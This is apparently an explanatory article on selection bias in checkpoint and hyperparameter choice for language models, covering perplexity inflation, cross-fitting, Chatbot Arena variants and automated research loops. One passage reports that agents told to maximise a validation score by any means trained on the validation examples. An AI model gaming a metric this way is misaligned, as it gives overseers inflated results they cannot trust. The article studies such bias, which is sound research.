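Choosing by held-out loss did worst. Over all 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (interval 0.22 to 1.32). The deficit was still 0.57 points when Chang and colleagues kept only every fourth checkpoint and the last, about five per run.

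In the maths runs, the loss rule did about as badly with 310 examples as with 32, so a noisy estimate of the loss doesn't seem to be the cause. This supports the view that loss is the wrong target for such tasks. It also suggests that a small sample picks much the same checkpoints as a larger one, which is mildly reassuring for a researcher who does want a low loss. But different checkpoints can have the same accuracy, so the rule may have picked different ones at the two sample sizes. In the commonsense runs, the estimated effect of extra data on the loss rule was too uncertain to show whether the data made a difference (0.42 points, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.13).

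### A flattering score or a worse choice

Schneider and colleagues define separate quantities for a flattering score and a worse choice in a search over settings:

meta-overfitting = true error of the current choice − its validation error

overtuning = true error of the current choice − lowest true error among the current and earlier choices

Meta-overfitting is how far the validation error of the chosen setting falls below its true error, and its average over many searches is called the optimism. Overtuning is how far the true error of the chosen setting exceeds the lowest true error among the settings the search had chosen so far. Suppose a search starts with a setting whose true error is 30 per cent, moves to one with 24 per cent, and ends on one with a true error of 25 per cent and a validation error of 22 per cent. The meta-overfitting is 3 points and the overtuning is 1 point. To compare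 different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement the search had made, which here is 6 points, so the relative overtuning is about 0.17. A value of 1 means that the search has lost all of that improvement.

They calculated relative overtuning for searches in seven public collections. About 60 per cent of the searches had none, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10 per cent, which they call severe, the final setting was worse than the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their searches, with severe cases in more than 15 per cent.

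These percentages leave out the 38.5 per cent of searches in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is near zero. They also measure only how good the chosen settings were, not how much the winning scores overstated performance. Schneider and colleagues consider this overstatement a side issue, because a search needs validation errors only to rank the settings.

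Both problems shrink with more data. Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches, each over 500 settings, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. In a statistical model they fitted to the results, having 5,000 cases instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by nearly half. For a linear classifier tuned for accuracy on a single held-out fifth of the data, the fitted inflation of the winning score was 3.0 percentage points with 500 cases, 1.7 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 5,000. The real inflation may have been somewhat larger, because they retrained the chosen classifier on all the data before testing it, which probably lowered its test error.

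Some of the searches minimised log loss, the measure closest to perplexity. Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it was less than half as large relative to the improvement. It may have been more common because accuracy on 100 validation cases can take only 101 values, which gives a search that uses accuracy fewer chances to change its choice.

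Schneider and colleagues also tested Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next and so might overfit more. It led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the resulting loss was about a quarter smaller. Its winning scores may have overstated performance on new data slightly more. This is some evidence that adaptive searches don't do much more damage than random ones, at least with a few hundred trials.

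### Settings that memorise the selection set

If there are enough settings to tune, a search can fit the selection set almost perfectly. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, showed this with a small language model. Weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, normally has one value for the whole model. Lorraine and colleagues gave each of the model's 13,280,400 weights its own value and adjusted these values by gradient descent to lower the loss on 10 validation sequences. The validation loss fell to nearly zero, which corresponds to a perplexity of nearly 1.

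Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, did the same with image classifiers, one of which had over 12 million settings. They used 50 training images and 50 validation images. All the classifiers reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on the validation images but did much worse on new ones.

Neither experiment trained the weights directly on the validation data. But millions of adjustable numbers can hold far more information about a selection set than the 4.3 bits in a choice among 20 checkpoints, so tuning them amounts to training on the selection set indirectly. Picking a checkpoint from a list cannot cause overfitting this severe.

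Lorraine and colleagues also tuned a model on the full Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and reported perplexity on both held-out splits.

| Settings tuned | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.72 | 71.91 |
| 7 | 69.22 | 66.40 |
| 1,691,951 | 68.18 | 66.14 |

Tuning seven settings lowered validation perplexity by 6.50 and test perplexity by 5.51, so about 85 per cent of the gain survived. Tuning nearly 1.7 million settings lowered validation perplexity by a further 1.04 but test perplexity by only 0.26, so about a quarter of the extra gain survived. The figures have no error bars, and the 0.26 drop in test perplexity could be due to chance.

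### Why the gap between two splits misleads

In every row of the Penn Treebank table, test perplexity is lower than validation perplexity. Someone who took the gap as a measure of optimism would conclude that tuning had made the validation score too pessimistic. More probably, the test text is easier to predict. The gap combines two effects:

test loss − selection loss = inflation of the selection score + extra difficulty of the test split

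We can't tell from one measured gap how much of it is optimism and how much is a difference in difficulty between the two samples. Even random samples from the same source differ in difficulty by chance. In the example with 200 documents, where t is 0.035 nats, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, more than three times the optimism of 0.015 nats at r = 0.95.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the gap is reversed. Gahtan and Bronstein (2026), in *Invertible Query-Key Coupling Composes with Attention Mechanisms*, tested a change to attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. They trained models from scratch for 30,000 steps, evaluated them every 1,000 steps, and reported the perplexity of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the disputed practice. They also scored the selected checkpoints of their largest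 models (455 million parameters) on the test split.

| Existing method and text length | Validation perplexity, without and with the change | Test perplexity, without and with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Differential Attention, 512 tokens, six seeds | 18.89 and 18.79 (p = 0.003) | 21.02 and 20.88 (p = 0.002) |
| Differential Attention, 1,024 tokens, three seeds | 19.50 and 19.20 (p = 0.0015) | 20.13 and 19.81 (p = 0.003) |
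| Standard attention, 512 tokens, three seeds | 19.56 and 19.48 (p = 0.19) | 21.79 and 21.76 (p = 0.21) |

The paper also adds its change to Differential Attention, an earlier variant of attention. All three comparisons had the same outcome on the test split as on the validation data. In the comparison most important to the paper's argument, which used six seeds, the advantage was 0.10 on validation data and 0.14 on test data, so it did not come from choosing checkpoints on the validation data.

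Checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain the rise in one model's perplexity from 18.89 to 21.02, because the same selection procedure at 1,024 tokens went with a rise of only 0.63. Whatever caused the larger rise affected the models with and without the change almost equally, so it had little effect on Gahtan and Bronstein's comparison of them.

Their result is good evidence that this comparison was sound, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the optimism. The models had seen little text for their size, so the best checkpoint probably came late in the run and few others had similar perplexity. When Gahtan and Bronstein trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, both models overfitted in the second half of training. Those runs would have been a harder test of selection, but the comparisons on the test split stop at 1,024 tokens.

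The test split was new to these checkpoints, but researchers had published scores on the same text for years, and those scores may have influenced which designs they kept. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) draws on perplexities for about 410 models from 226 papers that used Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 or WikiText-2. The two WikiText benchmarks share their validation and test text.

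### Separating inflation from difficulty

Swapping the roles of the two splits removes the difference in difficulty. Call the splits A and B, and let a be the checkpoint with the lowest loss on A and b the one with the lowest loss on B. Write L_A(a) for the loss of checkpoint a on split A, and so on. Averaging the two gaps gives

estimated optimism = ½ × {[L_B(a) − L_A(a)] + [L_A(b) − L_B(b)]}.

The same four losses can be regrouped by split:

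estimated optimism = ½ × {[L_B(a) − L_B(b)] + [L_A(b) − L_A(a)]}.

Each bracket is now the gap that Fregonara and colleagues measured, with loss in place of accuracy. Each gap compares two checkpoints on the same text, so it doesn't matter if one split is harder for both.

Suppose checkpoint a has a loss of 2.40 on A and 2.52 on B, while checkpoint b has 2.41 on A and 2.50 on B. The raw gap for a is 0.12 nats, which would be severe if it were all inflation, but most of it arises because B is harder than A. The estimate after swapping is 0.015 nats, half the sum of the differences between the checkpoints on B (0.02) and on A (0.01).

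A single pair of splits gives a rough estimate, which is exactly zero whenever both splits pick the same checkpoint. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more reliable, so Chang and colleagues used 200 and swapped the halves each time.

### The missing measurement for perplexity

None of these studies applied this method to the perplexity of fine-tuning checkpoints or reported r, the correlation between checkpoints' errors, for losses on individual documents. No one seems to have published a direct measurement of either, so the evidence for perplexity is indirect.

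The held-out curve itself gives an approximate upper limit. Consider the checkpoints on its flat stretch. Their average measured loss is an unbiased estimate of their average true loss, and the chosen checkpoint should be no worse, on average, than one picked from them at random. It follows that

optimism ≤ average of (mean measured loss − lowest measured loss),

where the outer average is over possible selection sets. If the measured losses on the flat stretch hardly differ, then selection can't have inflated the score by much. This requires the researcher to decide which checkpoints count as the flat stretch without picking them by their scores.

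*SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which introduces a Swedish language model, gives perplexities for 52 checkpoints. The perplexities barely changed after about the 15th epoch, and the paper warns that a difference of around 0.01 does not necessarily mean a better checkpoint. If that is the typical scatter, the reported perplexity was probably too low by no more than about 0.01. But the model's text collection has millions of documents, and the scatter could be much larger in a project with 200 held-out documents.

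The split-half experiment also allows a rough estimate of r, though only for accuracy. Suppose a run has 11 equally good checkpoints that each answer 75 per cent of 660 questions correctly. The standard error of each accuracy is 1.7 points, and the formula gives an optimism of 1.29 points when r is a little under 0.8. If the checkpoints really differ, r must be lower. The estimate is rough because the 1.29 points are an average over several tasks. Losses may also be more strongly correlated than right and wrong answers.

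Some of the data needed for a proper answer already exist. Chang and colleagues stored the loss of every checkpoint on every validation example for their 60 maths runs, so anyone with those records could calculate r without training a model. Heineman and colleagues released about 200 million results on individual benchmark questions, which could supply similar figures for pretraining checkpoints. Both datasets consist of fairly short answers, but longer documents may behave differently.

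A fuller experiment would start with several thousand documents that no run had trained on. A researcher would fine-tune with a few recipes, using several seeds for each, and save 20 checkpoints per run. She would score every checkpoint on every document, storing the total log-probability and the number of tokens. She would then draw 200 documents at random, find the checkpoint with the lowest loss on them, and subtract that loss from the same checkpoint's loss on all the other documents. Over many draws, differences in difficulty average out, and the mean difference in loss is the optimism. Repeating this with 50 and 1,000 documents would show how quickly the optimism shrinks as the sample grows. She should draw whole documents rather than single tokens, and calculate the intervals by resampling configurations.

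She would also have to score all the checkpoints on the same hardware. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that scoring the same weights on another type of graphics processor changed the loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.012 nats per token, nearly as much as the 0.015 nats of optimism she might be trying to detect.

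How much of the gain survives matters most when the selection set is small. *Byte Language Models* (2026) evaluates models on a validation set of 18,523 documents from the OLMo 3 project. With that many documents and the other assumptions of the worked example at r = 0.95, selection would lower a perplexity of 12 by only about 0.02. With 200 documents, the reported perplexity would be about 11.92 if r were 0.99 but about 11.65 if r were 0.8.

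## When reuse changes which method appears to win

Most papers report a perplexity to show that one method beats another. Suppose a researcher keeps the best-scoring checkpoint of method A and the best-scoring checkpoint of method B. On average over possible selection sets,

measured difference = true difference − (optimism of A − optimism of B),

where each difference is A's loss minus B's. Equal optimism cancels, which helps to explain why rankings mostly survived in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, who gave every architecture 30 settings. Published comparisons are often less even. People who propose a method usually try many versions of it, but they may run the baseline only once or copy its score from an older paper.

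### A tuned method against an untuned baseline

Suppose the researcher with 200 held-out documents wants to compare a new fine-tuning method with the standard one. The two are equally good, and every checkpoint from either has a true perplexity of 12. She runs the standard method once and scores only the last checkpoint. That score has no optimism, so it is about 12 on average. She then runs the new method with several settings and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss out of 100 candidates. With t = 0.035 and r = 0.95 as before, the optimism is 0.035 × √0.05 × 2.51, or 0.020 nats. The new method's reported perplexity is therefore about 11.76, which looks like a 2 per cent improvement.

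The false advantage shrinks quickly if she also searches a little for a good baseline, because m(K) grows slowly.

| Candidates for the baseline | Baseline's reported perplexity | New method's reported perplexity, best of 100 | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | 11.76 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 11.89 | 11.76 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 11.82 | 11.76 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 11.76 | 11.76 | none |

With a single baseline checkpoint, the new method would look better almost every time. If the baseline's errors are as correlated with the other checkpoints' errors as those are with each other, all 101 checkpoints are equally likely to have the lowest measured loss, so the baseline has only a 1 in 101 chance of coming out ahead. A significance test that compares the two losses document by document, at the usual 5 per cent level, would still declare the new method significantly better about 40 per cent of the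 time, compared with 2.5 per cent for a checkpoint picked in advance.

These figures assume normally distributed errors, equal correlations and 100 equally good candidates. Real differences among the candidates would reduce the optimism. Candidates from several runs may be less correlated than checkpoints from one run, which would increase the optimism. With 2,000 documents instead of 200, the false advantage would be about 0.6 per cent.

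Optimism can differ between methods even when they have the same number of candidates. If each method has 20 candidates, the reported perplexity is 11.82 for the baseline with r = 0.95 and 11.65 for the new method with r = 0.8.

### Language models after equal tuning

A longer search also finds better settings, which is a real improvement. A clean test set removes the optimistic bias from a comparison, but the method that was tuned more keeps the advantage of its better settings. Readers may then credit the method with an improvement that came from the tuning.

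Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found a case where this had reversed a ranking. They compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with the recurrent highway network (RHN), which had recently achieved some of the best published perplexities. They gave both designs the same parameter limit and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, dropout and a few other settings for each. The tuner needed thousands of evaluations to converge.

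| Design | Best earlier test perplexity they list, 24–28 million parameters | Test perplexity after equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |

On Penn Treebank, the older LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the newer RHN by only 3.2, so the LSTM overtook it. The LSTM also did better on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 65.9 against the RHN's 75.6. On a third dataset, Wikipedia text scored character by character, the two were about equal. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the RHN's designers had already tuned it heavily, which is hard to avoid while developing a new model.

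All the perplexities in the table come from a separate test set, so reuse of the selection set did not cause this reversal. Luck did play some part in the tuning. Melis and colleagues retrained the winning settings with new random seeds and found that the original run's validation perplexity was about one standard deviation lower than the reruns' average. On Penn Treebank, seeds and rounding in the arithmetic together accounted for a difference of roughly 0.4 in perplexity. The reruns used the same validation text, so they measure the original run's luck but not how well that text happened to suit the chosen settings. Melis and colleagues concluded that a gap of 1.0 between models trained this way was statistically robust, and the LSTM's lead of 3.9 is well above that.

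### Thirteen years of progress in metric learning

Metric learning trains a model to place images of the same class close together, for uses such as image search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most papers in the field had no validation set. Researchers instead measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value. This is the disputed practice, with accuracy in place of perplexity. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006.

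Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They gave each the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning, with four-fold cross-validation on half of the image classes. They trained each method ten times with its best settings and measured accuracy on the other half of the classes. Accuracy here is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

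| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Most accurate of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 68.1% (the contrastive loss) |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The reported progress shrank to a gain of three or four points on two datasets and none on the third. Choosing checkpoints on the test set was only one reason it had looked larger. Some papers had compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one. Before any metric learning, one commonly used network scored 51.1 per cent on the bird dataset and another scored 41.1. Many papers also copied low scores for the older methods from a 2016 paper that had implemented them badly. The fair protocol corrected all these faults at once, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent progress came from test-set selection.

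### The best score for a given search budget

Researchers can compare methods that were tuned with different numbers of trials by estimating how well each would have done with the same number. Expected validation performance is the best validation score a researcher should expect from n trials, and she estimates it from the B trials she actually ran. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of estimating it.

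For losses, sort the B results from worst to best and call them L₍₁₎ to L₍B₎. The estimator they recommend is

Vₙ = Σ L₍ᵢ₎ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ], summed over i = 1, …, B.

If someone draws n times at random from B results, with replacement, the chance that all the results drawn are among the i worst is (i/B)ⁿ. The chance that the best result drawn is number i, counting from the worst, is therefore (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ.

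Suppose a researcher tries five settings of a new method and gets validation losses of 2.65, 2.58, 2.55, 2.52 and 2.50. She tries only two settings of the baseline and gets 2.55 and 2.53. The new method's best loss is 0.03 nats lower. To compare the methods at an equal budget of two trials, she can calculate the expected lower loss of two results drawn at random, with replacement, from each method. The new method's results, in the order listed, have weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which give an expected best loss of 2.531. The baseline's results have weights of 1/4 and 3/4, which give 2.535. At equal budgets, the new method's advantage is only 0.004 nats.

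Drawing with replacement makes V slightly pessimistic, because the same result can come up twice. Another estimator, U, draws without replacement and is unbiased. In the example, it gives 2.524 for the new method and 2.530 for the baseline. But Dodge and colleagues found that U had the highest variance of the three estimators they studied, while V had the lowest mean squared error. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, one of which was better at every budget, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials to see how often each estimator ranked the worse one higher. U did so most often. When n equals B, U is the best score found, so the usual practice of reporting that score was the least reliable way to compare the two classifiers.

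Expected validation performance estimates the best validation score, not the winner's true loss, so it is still optimistic. But it compares both methods at the same number of trials, which makes their optimism more nearly equal. The formula assumes that trials are independent, as in random search. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so a researcher should count each whole run as one trial.

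### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model's score is based on its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private variants there and published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company could use votes to choose a variant, and the same votes could count towards that variant's public score.

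Sampling error is a bigger problem when comparing Arena variants than when choosing a checkpoint, because the variants are judged on different questions, by different voters and against different opponents, so they have little of their error in common.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. To test the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher score can get a better rank from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

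The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that the simulation combined luck in the votes with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

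That distinction is correct, but the ranking is still unfair if some companies test far more variants than others. Fresh data would not remove that advantage, just as it would not have removed the RHN's earlier lead over the LSTM. Arena answers that any company may submit as many variants as the system has room for.

Voting continues after release, and the new votes reduce the part that comes from luck. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If a score combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a bias of 11 points falls to about 7.

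### Races to a fixed validation loss

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight graphics processors to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that times fell from a starting point equivalent to 45 minutes in 2024 to a record of 3 minutes by January 2025. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one, after dozens of failed experiments.

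Contestants select training code using the same validation text that is used to judge records. The rules in the project's repository, *modded nanogpt*, forbid changes to the stream of validation text. They also require enough repeated runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Repeated runs guard against a lucky seed but not against code that happens to suit the validation text, because every run uses the same text. The rules do not require a score on other text.

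The significance test is also weaker after a long search. If a contestant tests 50 changes whose true average loss is just above 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Repeating only the winner with new seeds would catch most of these false records. This matters more for a claim that one small change saves 0.6 seconds than for the overall speed-up of more than thirty times, which is far too large to come from lucky selection.

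Another track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and related settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has had AI agents compete on this track, notes that results must pass a statistical threshold meant to stop people from searching for lucky seeds. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by 18 AI models and ranks each model by its best validated result. It also lists results after 24 hours.

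| AI model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps in best result | Length of run, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 after a day but finished behind both (fewer steps are better). The order therefore depends on the budget, and ranking by best result favours any model that had more attempts or more time.

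### Agents that keep whatever lowers the loss

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised automating this kind of search with a program called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures its validation loss. The agent keeps the edit if the loss improves and otherwise restores the old code. *Autoresearch*, a guide to the program, explains that every experiment uses the same file of validation text, which the model never trains on. The final score is the lowest loss measured, so it is a selected minimum like the researcher's, and the basic loop does not check it on fresh data.

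He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran such loops for 300 rounds and then measured the improvement on other text. One task was to train a 124-million-parameter model on web pages. They compared the ordinary loop with a random search that drew its edits from a list the AI had written at the start. They also tested a modified loop that encouraged more varied edits and undid changes when the gains stopped carrying over to the other text.

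| Search | Reduction in validation loss, in nats | Share that carried over | Reduction on other text, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.142 | 41% | 0.058 |
| Random search | 0.073 | 78% | 0.057 |
| Modified loop | 0.139 | 78% | 0.108 |

The ordinary loop did best of the three on validation loss, and nearly twice as well as random search. On the other text, it did no better than random search and only about half as well as the modified loop. The modified loop had an advantage there because it used that text every ten rounds. But averaged over four tasks, it also kept 74 per cent of its gain on data that no part of the loop had used, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary loop.

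These figures reflect both optimism and a change in the source of the text. The other text came from LAMBADA, a set of story passages, and C4, a different collection of web pages. An edit may really have improved prediction of the original web pages without helping on stories. The random search was scored on the same new sources and kept more of its gain, but it also made fewer and perhaps more basic improvements. Scoring the final models on fresh pages from the original source would have separated the two explanations.

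In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents choose models by validation score on eight tasks. They kept a second held-out set from the same source hidden until afterwards. For language modelling, each set had 5 million tokens from WikiText-103. The validation and hidden scores stayed close on all eight tasks, even though some searches lasted several hundred rounds.

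They attribute this to how little the agents' choices depended on the details of the validation data. In one test, a new agent received only the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. It came within 5 per cent of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. In another, the agent was told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, and did about as well as when it saw exact scores. With at most 50 models and seven improvements, those answers carry about 24 bits of information, far too little to memorise 5 million tokens.

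Bertran and colleagues did produce severe overfitting when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the hidden one.

Their main result is reassuring about agents that see only scores from a large validation set. It is less reassuring for small projects, and a tolerance of 5 per cent is too coarse to detect the 2 per cent false advantage in the 200-document example. An agent that tried 100 equally good edits on those documents would report the same false improvement as the researcher. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes another automated training loop, warns of this risk and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

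## Separate selection and test sets, and the alternatives

*MAGNET* recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report, which is easy when held-out text is plentiful. A researcher with only 200 held-out documents has to take the test set from the documents she would otherwise use to choose a checkpoint. This removes a bias but loses some precision, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what she wants to claim.

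### Splitting the documents and scoring once

The procedure has five steps.

1. Before training, group the held-out documents by source, such as author, website or conversation, and assign whole groups to the selection set or the test set.
2. Write down the candidates, the metric, the tokeniser, the context length and a rule for ties.
3. Score every candidate on the selection set, choose one and record the choice.
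4. Score that checkpoint, and no other, on the test set.
5. Report both perplexities, with the number of candidates and the number of documents in each set.

Grouping documents by source matters because they share names, topics and phrases. If half of a long conversation is in the selection set and the other half is in the test set, a checkpoint that suits the conversation will look good on both. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits and the standard splits that come with datasets both give overly optimistic estimates of performance. They also tried deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the hardest of these often underestimated the error on new samples of the same kind of text. A separate test set removes the effect of selection, but it can't guarantee the same perplexity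 on next year's documents.

The fourth step is the easiest to break. If the researcher changes the learning rate because she dislikes the test perplexity, her test set becomes a second selection set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes a similar problem with VQA-CP, a collection of questions about images. It has official training and test sets but no validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They couldn't just hold out some training data, because answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. The paper warns that tuning on the test set is especially risky here because the settings that suit it probably differ from those that suit the training data. Someone who fine-tunes on one kind of text and wants to report perplexity on another has the same problem, and needs two held-out sets of the second kind.

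### What the split costs

In the worked example, the loss measured on 200 documents has a standard error of 0.035 nats. If the researcher uses 100 documents for selection and 100 for testing, the standard error of her test loss is 0.05. The split removes 0.015 nats of optimism from the loss she reports but raises its standard error by about the same amount. Collecting more documents doesn't change this tradeoff, because the optimism and the added standard error both shrink with the square root of the sample size.

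However, a bias and a standard error are not directly comparable. The root-mean-square error, √(bias² + variance), combines them into one measure of how far a typical report is from the truth. The table shows this error for 20 equally good checkpoints, under the same assumptions as before.

| Design | Bias, in nats | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on all 200, r = 0.95 | −0.015 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
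| Choose and report on all 200, r = 0.8 | −0.030 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Choose and report on all 200, r = 0 | −0.066 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| Choose on 100, report on the other 100 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At r = 0.95, the biased figure is usually closer to the truth than the unbiased one. The two designs perform equally well at r = 0.64, regardless of the number of documents. The estimates of r for accuracy range from 0.6 to 0.8, mostly above that point, and r may be higher for losses. If the researcher only wants a rough idea of how good her checkpoint is, she can reasonably decide not to split.

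The case for splitting is stronger when other people will use the reported perplexity. Averaging over repeated studies reduces sampling error but not optimism. The average of the split scores has the smaller error over six or more studies like this one, each with its own documents, even at r = 0.95.

Splitting the documents is also better for comparing methods, because most of the added noise cancels. In the earlier example of a new method with 100 candidates and a baseline with a single checkpoint, reusing the same documents gives the measured difference a root-mean-square error of 0.022 nats, nearly all of it bias. Choosing on 100 documents and scoring both methods on the other 100 reduces the error to 0.016 nats, despite halving the test data. The split has this advantage because the two methods had unequal numbers of candidates. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set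 barely changes the rankings when every model gets the same treatment.

Splitting also makes the choice of checkpoint noisier. Suppose two checkpoints have true losses 0.01 nats apart, which is a perplexity of 12 against 12.12. With r = 0.95, the researcher picks the better one 81 per cent of the time with 200 documents and 74 per cent with 100. The drop in accuracy makes the chosen checkpoint worse by less than 0.001 nats on average, since she rarely confuses checkpoints that are far apart. She could therefore put more documents in the test set. With 50 for selection and 150 for testing, the standard error of the test score is 0.041, and she still picks the better checkpoint two times in three.

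### A third held-out set

When researchers must use one held-out set both to choose an epoch and to compare methods, they may start making the comparisons on the test set. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, argues that this has happened in language research. Researchers once used the development set to compare versions of a model and the test set only to confirm the main result. With neural networks, most people now also use the development set to pick the best epoch of every run. This has made development scores too favourable, so more of the comparisons have moved to the test set.

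To check this, he counted how many new models each paper had scored on test data, using 100 random papers from 2010 and 100 from 2020 at a leading conference. Half of the 2010 papers had tested fewer than four, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. The counts come from a single annotator, who often had to work out which split a result came from.

Van der Goot proposes a third held-out set, called the tune set. Researchers use it to pick the epoch, the development set to compare settings and designs, and the test set to confirm the result. He tested this with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on nine collections of text. Each collection supplied 1,000 sentences for each of the three held-out sets. He kept the sentences in their original order, which was often chronological, so that sentences from one source would mostly stay together.

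The extra set often changed which settings looked best but had little effect on the final models. The largest difference in test accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The benefit of the extra set is that researchers can use the development set for comparisons and error analysis without having already used it to pick the epoch.

The main drawback is that each set has less data. Dividing the example's 200 documents into three equal parts would raise the standard error of the test score to 0.061 nats. To recover some of the data, Van der Goot suggests that once the researcher has fixed her settings, she can add the tune set to the training text for the final run and pick the epoch on the development set. The development score is then optimistic again, but the test set is still unused.

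### Scoring on every document without reuse

A researcher can also use every document for both purposes, as long as she never scores a choice on documents that influenced it. The simplest method is cross-fitting. She chooses checkpoint a on half A and scores it on half B, then chooses checkpoint b on B and scores it on A:

cross-fitted loss = ½ × [L_B(a) + L_A(b)].

In the earlier example used to estimate optimism, checkpoint a had a loss of 2.40 on A and 2.52 on B, and checkpoint b had 2.41 on A and 2.50 on B. The cross-fitted loss is ½ × (2.52 + 2.41) = 2.465, a perplexity of 11.76. Over all the documents, b has the lower loss, 2.455, so selecting and reporting on the same documents would give a perplexity of 11.65.

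In the 200-document example, cross-fitting removes the optimistic bias and keeps the standard error at about 0.035 nats, because every document contributes to the score. It estimates the average true loss of checkpoints chosen this way from 100 documents. If the two halves select different checkpoints, a and b, the figure is not an estimate of either one's loss. If the researcher then keeps the checkpoint that is best on all 200 documents, the figure slightly overestimates its loss, because selecting on 200 documents works a little better than selecting on 100.

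Repeating the procedure over many random halves makes the result depend less on any one division, but each division must still keep text from the same source in the same half. Repetition can also show how fragile a ranking is. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick tested nine programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, each announced as the best of its time. They could reproduce the results on the standard split, but they could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings when they drew new training and test sets at random.

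Nested cross-validation also repeats the training. The researcher divides all her data, including the training text, into F parts. She sets one part aside, trains on the others, chooses by an inner cross-validation within those parts, and scores the result on the part she set aside. She repeats this for each part and averages the scores. Varma and Simon recommended this method for the small medical datasets in which they had found such large biases.

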